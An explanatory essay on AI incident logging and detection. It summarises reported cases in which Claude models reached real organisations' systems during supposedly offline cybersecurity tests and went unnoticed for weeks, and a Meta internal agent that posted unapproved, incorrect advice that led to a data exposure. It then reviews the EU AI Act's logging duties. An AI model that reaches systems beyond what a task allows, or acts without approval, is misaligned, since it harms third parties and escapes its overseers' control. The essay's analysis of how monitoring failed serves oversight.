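Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations during tests that the company and an outside partner wrongly thought had no internet access. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic started to review its transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and identified all three incidents the next day. By then, the evidence from April had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

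The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the activity either. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, but an outside event did prompt the review.

Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, about one in 23,500, were involved. Someone who read a random 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. An alarm on any outside connection from a test that was supposed to be offline would probably have worked much better and raised few false alarms. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

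The first review was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* explains that the company had overlooked a set of test sessions until August. Anthropic then extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. A search this large is reassuring about the records it covered, but it relies on the same kind of automated reading as the first review.

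Meta's data exposure was much shorter. An engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the incorrect advice, and the resulting change gave unauthorised employees access to sensitive company and user data. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026), published on 19 March, dates the incident to the previous week and says Meta restored the correct access after about two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports over two hours, and Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports almost two.

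These reports all draw on the same story in The Information, and none of them establishes when or how Meta noticed the problem. The exposure lasted two hours, so detection took at most that long, although Srikumar and Nguyen describe the two hours as the time before anyone caught the problem. A perfect log of the agent's actions might not have shortened the delay. According to Meta, the agent only posted an answer, so its log would have contained a forum post, while the evidence of the exposure was in the records of who could open which data.

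### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deploying company need to monitor the system in use.

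Under Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this period. A company that deletes older entries can still use a hash chain if it keeps the hash of the last deleted entry as the new starting point.

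These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

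The logging articles address completeness only for the events they describe. They don't require a hash chain or any other way to detect altered records, although the Act has separate cybersecurity requirements. Deployers must monitor their systems, but the articles set no deadline for reading a log.

Six months may also be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that deleted each log after six months would no longer have had the records. The Act might not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to keep those logs, because both companies' incidents happened during internal training or evaluation, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.
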